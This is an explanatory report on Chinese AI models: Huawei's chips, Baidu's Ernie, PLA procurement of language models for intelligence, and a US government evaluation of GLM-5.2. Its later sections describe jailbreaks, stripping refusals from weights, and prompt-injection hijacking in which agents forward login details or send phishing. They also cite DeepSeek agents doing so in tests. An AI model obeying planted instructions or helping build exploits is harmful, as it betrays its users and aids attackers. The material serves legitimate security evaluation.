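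In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared statistical patterns in the 72-billion-parameter model's weights with those in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied this and said it had trained the model independently on Ascend chips. The dispute matters for safety testing because a model derived from Qwen might inherit some of Qwen's abilities and weaknesses. But the analysis did not settle the question, so tests of Qwen cannot replace tests of Pangu.

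### Ascend chips and US export controls

Huawei's chips probably matter more for dual-use capacity than Pangu does. Hackers and propagandists can download better Chinese models than Pangu for free, but the number of chips an organisation can use limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run at once.

Huawei and its partners reported in June 2025 that an Ascend 910C chip in a large cluster generated about 1,900 tokens a second when running DeepSeek-R1. That is enough for nearly 100 simultaneous users at roughly 20 tokens a second each. The figure excludes the separate chips that process users' input, and agents that read long documents need many of those. Even so, a few hundred chips could keep thousands of agents scanning networks or sorting posts.

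The United States has tried to restrict both the chips China can buy and those it can make. It put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In 2020, it extended the rules to foreign factories that use American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best processors. Since October 2022, controls have also covered Nvidia's most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines. In December 2024, the United States added the fast memory that AI chips need. But in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

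These controls both hurt and help Huawei. They leave its manufacturers with older equipment, so each Ascend chip is slower than Nvidia's best and harder to make in quantity. Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them and, by SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate, outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip rack while using almost four times as much electricity. But the controls also give Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and their business brings it money and experience that improve its products.

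Running a model on Ascend has proved easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, met repeated technical failures and returned to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei's chips to run the model. In January 2026, Z.ai said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. CNAS noted that Z.ai's much larger GLM-5, released in February, was compatible with Huawei chips, which means that it can run on them but doesn't establish which chips Z.ai used to train it.

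According to CNAS, Chinese AI developers do face a shortage of chips. Z.ai has described "pushing every chip to its limit" just to answer customers' requests, and its co-founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap with American developers might be widening. CNAS also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the US would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips.

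A shortage on that scale slows the training of frontier models and raises the cost of monitoring a whole country's internet. It does much less to stop a small team, because one intrusion or a few hundred personas require little computing. Ascend therefore matters most for large, continuous state projects. Washington also can't cut off such projects' supply of chips made in China by refusing an export licence.

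Baidu has a smaller role of the same kind. Its Kunlun chip unit sells the M100 and plans to release the stronger M300 in 2027. Baidu also runs a marketplace where more than 100 suppliers sell access to AI models. The marketplace handles over 700 billion tokens a day, according to 财经网, and checks that each supplier delivers the model it advertises. These checks protect buyers from fraud but do not screen them for misuse.

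### How little outsiders have tested

The summary of the CNAS report wrongly implies that CNAS assessed Baidu's Ernie in detail. It names Baidu as one of China's seven leading developers and says that a detailed assessment of their systems revealed concrete threats. But the list of seven in the body of the report has ByteDance in place of Baidu, and the assessment covers the companies on that list. Huawei is on neither list.

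Ernie and Pangu do not appear in CNAS's charts, which label models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance and list Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 among the models without data. CNAS took some of its hacking figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety research organisation. Concordia tested models on CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles that require finding hidden text, and allowed 30 interactions per attempt. That limit makes models easier to compare but may understate what a patient attacker could get from them.

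Concordia may have tested these models even though they aren't labelled in someone else's chart. In November 2025, it launched a public monitoring platform that tracks leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control. The platform measures both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, which is the right combination for judging misuse. Concordia's work is also evidence against the common complaint that nobody in China examines these dangers.

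Other Chinese testing is harder to use. A technical standard for AI services that register with the regulator calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and a refusal rate of at least 95%. Much of that standard concerns political and social content, and the authorities don't routinely publish each model's results. In December 2024, Baidu and Huawei also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These included testing models for risks, but they don't show how the models performed.

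The contents list of Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has chapters on language, vision and audio benchmarks but no section on safety or misuse. Closed access has also made it harder for outsiders to test Baidu's models. Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives no intelligence score for that preview and notes that it has no public API. With the November release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash's weights, any laboratory with enough hardware can now test that model without asking Baidu.

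### What carries over from other Chinese models

Test results for DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi justify a rough guess about Ernie's and Pangu's abilities. Chinese developers use similar designs and train on similar kinds of data, so a model that matches Kimi on many coding and agent tests will probably also be of some use to an intruder. The guess is only rough because a good score on one test doesn't reliably predict a good score on another, as Qwen4-Max's uneven results showed.

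Results about safeguards carry over much less. How often a model refuses depends on choices its developer made late in training, so two equally skilled models can refuse at quite different rates. DeepSeek's weak refusals are therefore no evidence that ERNIE 5.1 refuses weakly. They also give no reassurance about ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which Baidu released before that stage of training.

Baidu and Huawei have the same legal duties to Chinese intelligence as DeepSeek. It is reasonable to treat Ernie as a capable model family with useful tools for making propaganda, and Huawei as a supplier of computing power that state projects could use. Neither the monitoring dataset nor the CNAS report provides the kind of evidence needed to show that either company's models have made attacks or influence campaigns more effective.

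## Chinese military use of language models for intelligence work

Much intelligence work consists of reading foreign newspapers, technical papers, social media posts and shipping records, then writing short reports on what commanders need to know. Open-source intelligence is the part of this work that relies on public material. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have written about using language models for it since 2023, and military buyers have since named DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models in purchasing notices.

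*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, is the most detailed public account of the Chinese military's use of language models for intelligence work. Haver worked from patent applications, procurement notices, articles in PLA newspapers and journals, and vendors' publicity. She concluded that the PLA had designed intelligence tools around language models and had probably bought some. She did not check whether the tools work, and she warned that people who build or sell them have reason to exaggerate.

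### What the patents describe

Haver found six patent applications from PLA institutes and the defence industry that apply language models to intelligence tasks.

| Filed | Applicant | Task | Models mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy of Military Science, War Research Institute | Turn online news into datasets of political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Extract events from text | None listed by Haver |
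| September 2024 | Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | Summarise open-source material cheaply | GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Gopher, ChatGLM, Ernie, Qwen-VL and others |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Process satellite imagery on request | Llama 2, Code Llama |
| October 2024 | Research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker | Support every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
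| December 2024 | Academy of Military Science, Information Research Center | Write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

A model's appearance in the last column is weak evidence that the inventors used it. The Systems Engineering Institute's list includes Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released, so at least part of the list is a survey of the field. The War Research Institute more specifically described how it would use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface to train its own model further.

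The Norinco institute's design is the most ambitious. Its inventors start from ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Z.ai (then Zhipu) and Tsinghua University, and train it further on public material, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. They sort this material into nine datasets and derive two more from them. The first contains worked examples for the extra training, and military specialists check it. The second is a searchable store of recent intelligence. The system adds relevant passages from this store to each request, so the model can use recent reports as well as what it learned in training. A bank would follow nearly the same steps to build an assistant for its internal documents.

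In the satellite application, a user asks for information about a target area, and an agent works out which data it needs, prepares the data and runs the analysis. Llama 2 accepts only text, so the language model presumably plans the work while other software examines the images.

### What "likely" means

Haver writes that the PLA and the defence industry have "very likely" built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and others, and that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence. Recorded Future takes these terms from Directive 203, a 2015 standard for US intelligence agencies, which defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. These probabilities are based on an analyst's judgement rather than a count of similar cases.

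A conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps is less likely to be true than any one of them. If an army has likely bought a tool, and likely uses it if it has bought it, the chance that both are true is 30% to 64%.

In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters. The committees took this, with "moderate confidence", as a sign that Zhipu and the unit had a line of communication. Analysts use "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence to grade the quality of their sources, separately from how probable the conclusion is. The committees did not describe what the visitors discussed.

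### One report, from question to commander

In early 2026, a Chinese firm called Jing'an advertised the kind of product that such tools could help make. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the firm claimed to have cross-checked ship and flight data over a few days, found more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements. US officials doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications but were concerned about the firm's intent.

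Suppose a PLA naval staff wants a similar report every morning on US warships in the western Pacific. Someone first has to turn that request into a list of things to look for, such as port calls, tanker flights and airspace closure notices. A model can draft the list in seconds, and an officer can easily spot items that don't make sense.

Software then collects, say, 3,000 items a day: local news in several languages, transponder signals, satellite pictures and posts by sailors' families. An analyst who spent two minutes on each would need 100 hours. A model can translate them all overnight and discard most of them, which probably saves more labour than any other step. It can also discard an important item, and nobody will notice the mistake because nobody checks what was discarded.

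Next, the model turns each useful item into a record of which ship did what, where and when. If a newspaper says that a destroyer left on Tuesday, the model may record the date of the wrong Tuesday. An error rate of 1% would put 30 false entries among 3,000 records, and they would look the same as the true ones.

An opponent can deceive the system at the same point. A warship can turn off its transponder or broadcast a false position, and an opposing intelligence service can plant a story with a generated photograph. If ten websites copy that story, the system may count them as ten confirmations unless it traces them to a common origin. The opponent can also use a language model to write ten versions that don't look copied.

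The model then drafts the report. It might write that the destroyer has left Yokosuka for the Taiwan Strait when the records show only the departure, because reports of this kind usually give a destination. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. The usual remedy is to link every sentence to the records behind it and have an analyst check the links, which takes up some of the time saved.

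Bias is harder to catch because a biased report may cite only genuine records. A model trained on earlier reports that assumed hostile intent will tend to interpret a routine port visit as preparation for war. Haver considers this a particular danger for China, whose intelligence services reportedly face pressure to conform to Communist Party ideology and tend to assume the worst of foreigners. Developers who want to sell to the PLA have a reason to build models whose output fits that ideology and those assumptions.

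A senior commander may read only a two-line summary, and a model can easily change "may have left" to "left" when it shortens the text. The next satellite picture could expose the mistake, but only if somebody kept the original claim and compares it with the picture.

### The PLA's own doubts

PLA writers have also described many of these problems. An August 2024 article in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, argued that large models could write intelligence briefs and pick out main points but could not replace up-to-date intelligence, because they are limited to the information in their training data. The Norinco institute's searchable store addresses that objection, but how well it does so depends on someone keeping it filled with accurate reports.

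In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned more bluntly that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. Other researchers at the academy, working with two civilian universities, adapted Meta's Llama 13B for open-source military intelligence but still judged that current models hallucinate too much for direct use in that work. This second group was presumably arguing for its own specialised model, but its experience of trying to build one makes its criticism more credible than an outsider's.

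A November 2023 article from the academy warned that rivals might use AI to forge technical documents. It also noted that the best material for training an intelligence model is secret, and that training on it creates a new way for it to leak, a problem civilian developers rarely face. The article recommended introducing the technology gradually, measuring whether it helps, keeping people in the workflow and making every output traceable to its source.

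In June 2024, Chinese police academics at the People's Public Security University also warned that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. A model that follows the party line would address their concern but worsen the bias that worries Haver.

The PLA is also interested in deceiving others. In April 2025, the Norinco institute obtained a separate patent on using OpenAI's video generator, Sora, for "cognitive warfare". Haver advises Western agencies to prepare for Chinese counterintelligence to plant convincing fakes in the public sources that those agencies read.

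### What the military has tried to buy

Haver found hundreds of probable references to generative AI in military and defence industry procurement records, most from late 2023 onwards. Only three notices were likely purchases, or attempted purchases, of generative AI for intelligence work. In April 2025, a buyer wanted software to collect, translate and analyse news and social media, answer questions about them and write reports. A November 2024 tender was for a system to detect signs of infectious disease outbreaks online, which a civilian health ministry might also want. In August 2024, a state shipbuilding institute sought tools to process technical documents for science and technology intelligence. Haver classed fifteen more projects as plausible but unconfirmed.

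The shipbuilding institute asked for an "OpenAI interface", and Haver inferred that it probably wanted OpenAI's technology. But the institute may have meant only the request format that OpenAI introduced, which engineers commonly call an OpenAI interface. Many programs that run other companies' models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, accept requests in that format.

The largest contract dataset comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations between January 2023 and December 2024. CSET looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Close to three quarters of them were private vendors with no declared state ownership, which together won 764 contracts. These figures don't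 reflect the contracts' value. State-owned companies and research institutions still made up eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners.

These awards cover AI of every kind, and the period ends a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they reveal little about which language models the PLA prefers. CSET's research on requests for proposals is more informative. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that researchers found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which draws on thousands of earlier requests, describes interest in systems that process huge volumes of public data for strategic decisions, and in more systematic use of deepfakes.

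DeepSeek quickly became the favourite. Haver counted more than 150 references to it in procurement records between February and late May 2025, though the total counts some notices more than once. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, then collected dozens of PLA procurement documents that called for DeepSeek tools. Private companies won most of the contracts, according to the foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, perhaps because they react faster to the market than state-owned firms. Police bodies also adopted DeepSeek, to a lesser extent, and some pilot projects were already running.

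Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, BusinessWorld reported in October 2025. Reuters could not verify every tender in Jamestown's collection. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered its questions about military use.

Some more recent notices name several models. According to IANS, one from January 2026 was for servers for a command information system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May, a buyer wanted DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to help write software and build agents on an internal network with no internet connection. Such buyers seem to treat the models as interchangeable. A third notice, in July, specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range and included support with "intelligent attack". This notice concerns training, whereas hackers have used DeepSeek in documented break-ins.

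### From paperwork to working systems

A patent application shows that someone thought an idea was worth protecting or worth adding to an institute's publication record. An award notice is more informative than a tender because it names a supplier. None of these documents shows whether the supplier delivered, whether analysts use the software daily, or whether their reports improved.

The evidence that comes closest to showing actual use concerns TRS, a Beijing data company. TRS built its "Tuotian" model on DeepSeek and derived a version for open-source intelligence. In its 2024 annual report, TRS listed the PLA National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among that version's customers, and said its open-source intelligence business had gained 90 new defence clients and earned 25 million yuan ($3.4 million). This is better evidence than a brochure because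 a listed company risks penalties for false statements in an annual report. However, two of the named customers are universities, which may be studying the tool more than using it for intelligence work.

DataExa, another supplier, claims its "Tianji" model has more than 70 military uses. A company video shows its intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, but a video made for customers isn't evidence of how often anyone uses the chatbot. GoLaxy, whose leaked files mention military clients, sells to the same market.

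Public records probably also understate military use. The PLA has little reason to publish its most sensitive purchases, and an officer who downloads an open-weight model needs no contract. The records suggest that parts of the PLA have moved from writing about these tools to buying them, but nobody outside the PLA has shown that the tools produce better intelligence. Haver thinks the result depends heavily on whether the PLA judges its trials honestly. If officers mistake poor results for good ones, the tools could make Chinese intelligence worse.

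PLA researchers have also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This method, called distillation, produces a smaller specialised model that can run locally without the computing power needed to build a frontier system.

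### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies". Congress ordered the list in 2021 to cover companies that China's military controls or that contribute to the country's defence industry. The list now has 188 entries (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision* reported that the Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with companies on its blacklist, or subsidiaries they control, since 30 June. From 2027, the restrictions should also cover those companies' products bought through other suppliers. The listing imposes no direct sanctions and doesn't stop American businesses from downloading Qwen.

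The Pentagon's stated case against Alibaba is that the company is affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned enterprises, and that it contributes to the defence industry through ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba sued on 23 June. It said it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the commission. It also said that every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules, and its lawyers wrote that "a regulator is not an affiliate". The company also claims violations of due process and free speech, according to Dang (2026), *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

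Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026) reported that Baidu "categorically" rejected its inclusion on the list and said there was no credible justification for it. Tang's account gives the Pentagon's grounds for listing Alibaba but not for listing Baidu.

On 26 October, a federal judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against a related law that bars the Pentagon from working with companies whose lobbyists also represent listed firms (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba's lobbyists had dropped the company as a client when the law took effect. The ruling left Alibaba on the list. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, lost its own challenge to a listing in 2025 and has appealed.

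The affiliations that the Pentagon cites against Alibaba are with state bodies and do not involve Qwen. Tenders that name Qwen would add little to that case unless they also showed that Alibaba sold or supported the model.

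## The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests what Chinese AI models can do. It had published three reports on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, with public weights, on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

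According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind the American frontier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it about four months behind in that area.

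### Running the model locally

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use a copy hosted by Z.ai or another company, because a host can add filters or hidden instructions that change the results. CAISI therefore tested roughly what a private user would get by running the downloaded weights. It warned that results from Z.ai's service might differ, especially on safeguards.

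An evaluator who hosts a model can also misconfigure it in ways its developer would not, making a good model look poor. The model page *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists 753 billion parameters, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. CAISI used a version that stores each parameter in one byte, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. This rounding can make the model somewhat less accurate. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, to check that neither the rounding nor a configuration error had lowered the model's performance, and it reproduced Z.ai's scores.

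GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without the prompt Z.ai recommends, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure.

Reproducing two scores did not confirm Z.ai's broader claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bugs to fix, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, close to the 79% that CAISI (2026) measured in the spring for the older Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. The private result is probably the better guide, because Z.ai could not have prepared the model for the test. The two tests also measure different skills, which may explain part of the difference.

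For most agent tests, CAISI gave each model a fixed budget of "weighted" tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, new or reread, count at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 15 million, one million of them new, would use 930,000 weighted tokens. The limit for each hacking puzzle was one million.

### ExploitBench and CTF-Archive

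*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it does not have to discover the flaw. An attacker is in much the same position when a company has published a fix but not all its users have installed it.

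The benchmark has 16 milestones in five levels. At the lowest level, the model has to make V8 run the faulty code. The next four levels require it to trigger the flaw, control memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain the damage), reach memory outside it, and take over the program and run code of the attacker's choosing. The grading program uses new random values each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer.

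Lee and Brumley tested GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, along with several American models. They ran each model three times on each of 41 flaws and, for each stage, counted the flaws on which the model reached that stage at least once.

| Stage reached | GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 38 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 13 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
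| Controls memory inside the sandbox | 3 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Runs the attacker's code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, performed far better than the other models, and its lead grew at the stages that matter most to an attacker.

CAISI developed CTF-Archive from 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, the same kind as in CyBench, on an Arizona State University training platform. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, whereas CAISI's ExploitBench score is the percentage of all available milestones reached.

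| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | No score |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 32 (estimate) |

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for milestones short of a working exploit. If all 16 milestones applied to every flaw, the model reached between three and four per flaw on average. The two lowest levels alone contain five milestones, so GLM-5.2 could have earned this score without completing any exploit. On CTF-Archive, it solved about 112 of the 285 puzzles outright and came closer to Opus 4.8 than it did on ExploitBench.

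Two other evaluators reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) places GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but further behind on long simulated attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), from the private security research firm Irregular, puts it in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but rates it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, often completing an early step and then failing to build on it. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive don't test that weakness directly, because each of their tasks involves a single target.

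The exact scores are less certain than their margins of error suggest. In a joint test later that July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figure as 24.4%, three points above CAISI's earlier result. CAISI's reported standard error was only 0.9 points, but it does not cover differences in how evaluators run the test.

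One such difference is whether the evaluator sends automatic reminders to keep working or submit an attempt. CAISI used these reminders. When Lee and Brumley did the same, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 and GLM-5.1 stayed at three.

### One scale for many tests

CAISI combines results from different tests using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. Because a raw score depends on how hard the questions were, the method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The estimates are the values that best fit the full record of which models solved which tasks. Solving a task that most models fail is therefore evidence of higher ability than solving an easy one.

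On CAISI's scale, a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. Every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, or a 2.5/3.5 chance of success, about 71%. The same 400 points would raise a 1% chance to only about 9%, and a 90% chance to about 99%. A large lead therefore raises the success rate most on tasks of middling difficulty for the two models.

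In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI rated that model at 800 for overall ability, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI expresses a Chinese model's lag in months by comparing it with the American models that had reached the same level earlier. It rates hacking ability separately from overall ability, using ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older tests, CyBench and CVE-Bench. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and used the same method to estimate the full score of 32% from those results.

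This version of the method simplifies by giving each model a single ability, as if every task in the group drew on the same skill. Yet Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench and scored about five points lower on CTF-Archive. A single hacking rating is good enough to track the frontier over time, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular model could carry out a particular attack.

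### Ability and access

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards turned off, because filters that block requests would have hidden some of the models' ability. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, so the scores do not show what a member of the public could get from each model. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards in the test.

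An ordinary Anthropic customer may therefore be unable to use all the capability that Opus 4.8 showed in scoring 38.1, while a criminal with the hardware to run GLM-5.2 can use everything that earned it 21.4. American models were clearly better at building exploits, but whether they were also more useful to an unauthorized attacker depends on how well their safeguards work, which CAISI tested separately.

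The capability tests may also understate what a determined attacker could get out of GLM-5.2. CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals in place and did not test copies altered to remove them. The UK institute said its own results probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to improve their performance. The institute also found that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 at the developers' advertised prices, so the same money would pay for more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

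None of these tests measures how much the model helps a person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and trials that compare people with and without access to it. CAISI's hacking scores come from automated tests. Novices might get less from GLM-5.2 than those scores suggest because they can't tell when it makes a mistake, while experts might get more by correcting it.

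### Refusing questions but building exploits

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits.

The question set contained 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, including planning attacks, sabotaging systems and evading defences. CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose because many hacking tasks are otherwise legitimate. Other AI models graded whether GLM-5.2 had fully complied.

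CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. CAISI then counted how many of the specific terms needed for a useful answer appeared in each response. The jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a response that appears to comply can still be too vague to be useful.

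The ten exploit tasks came from ExploitBench. This time, the American models had the same safeguards as their public versions. CAISI recorded how many messages each model completed before it stopped or a safeguard blocked it, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

These results are compatible because the purpose of a dual-use request is often impossible to tell from its text. Suppose someone gives a model a browser flaw and its patch and asks for a working exploit. The sender may be an engineer at the browser company who needs to know how urgent the repair is, an independent researcher seeking the $10,000 Google offers for the first working exploit for each flaw in ExploitBench, or a criminal who wants to attack people who haven't updated their browsers. All three could send the same request, and the criminal can easily add that she has permission.

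Agents make the problem harder because they divide the work into small steps. A model may compile a program, read an error report, change a line and try again. Legitimate programmers routinely do the same, so a safeguard that checks one message at a time has little evidence for telling misuse from ordinary work. The provider of a closed model can also check the account's history, but a downloaded model usually has only the information its user gives it.

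GLM-5.2's refusals probably stop people who are careless or honest about their intentions, but they do little against an attacker who leaves out the reason for the request. Training the model to refuse all exploit development would address this weakness, but it would also take the tool away from defenders who need to know which flaws are dangerous. The test does not show whether Z.ai chose this compromise or did not train the model for such tasks.

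Ten tasks are also a small sample. A model that randomly refused a quarter of such requests would still refuse none in a set of ten about once in 18 tries. ExploitBench's instructions also describe the grading tools, which could make the work look like an exercise, and GLM-5.2 might be more cautious if the target were a named hospital. But SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

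CAISI considers its refusal results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested the model only with prompts. Anyone with the weights can also edit them to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. A skilled attacker may therefore be able to misuse GLM-5.2 despite its good result on the 30 questions.

### Hijacking with planted instructions

Agent hijacking harms the person using the model. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might forward login details to the attacker. This can happen because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to obey.

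CAISI tested this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It placed attacks in all three kinds of material to try to make the agents carry out four malicious tasks. It selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, task and type of material, using separate trials to keep the final test fair. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

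That result could simply mean that Z.ai had trained the model to resist well-known attacks. CAISI therefore also used a program that invents new attacks and uses the model's responses to find stronger ones. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This test involved only one malicious task and one type of material, with five runs, so it supports only CAISI's cautious conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open models.

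Even the best models remain vulnerable to attackers with enough time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, succeeding at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. GLM-5.2's perfect score against the 31 public attacks therefore does not justify letting it handle confidential email unsupervised.

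### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, described much weaker security. It found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one of these tests, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

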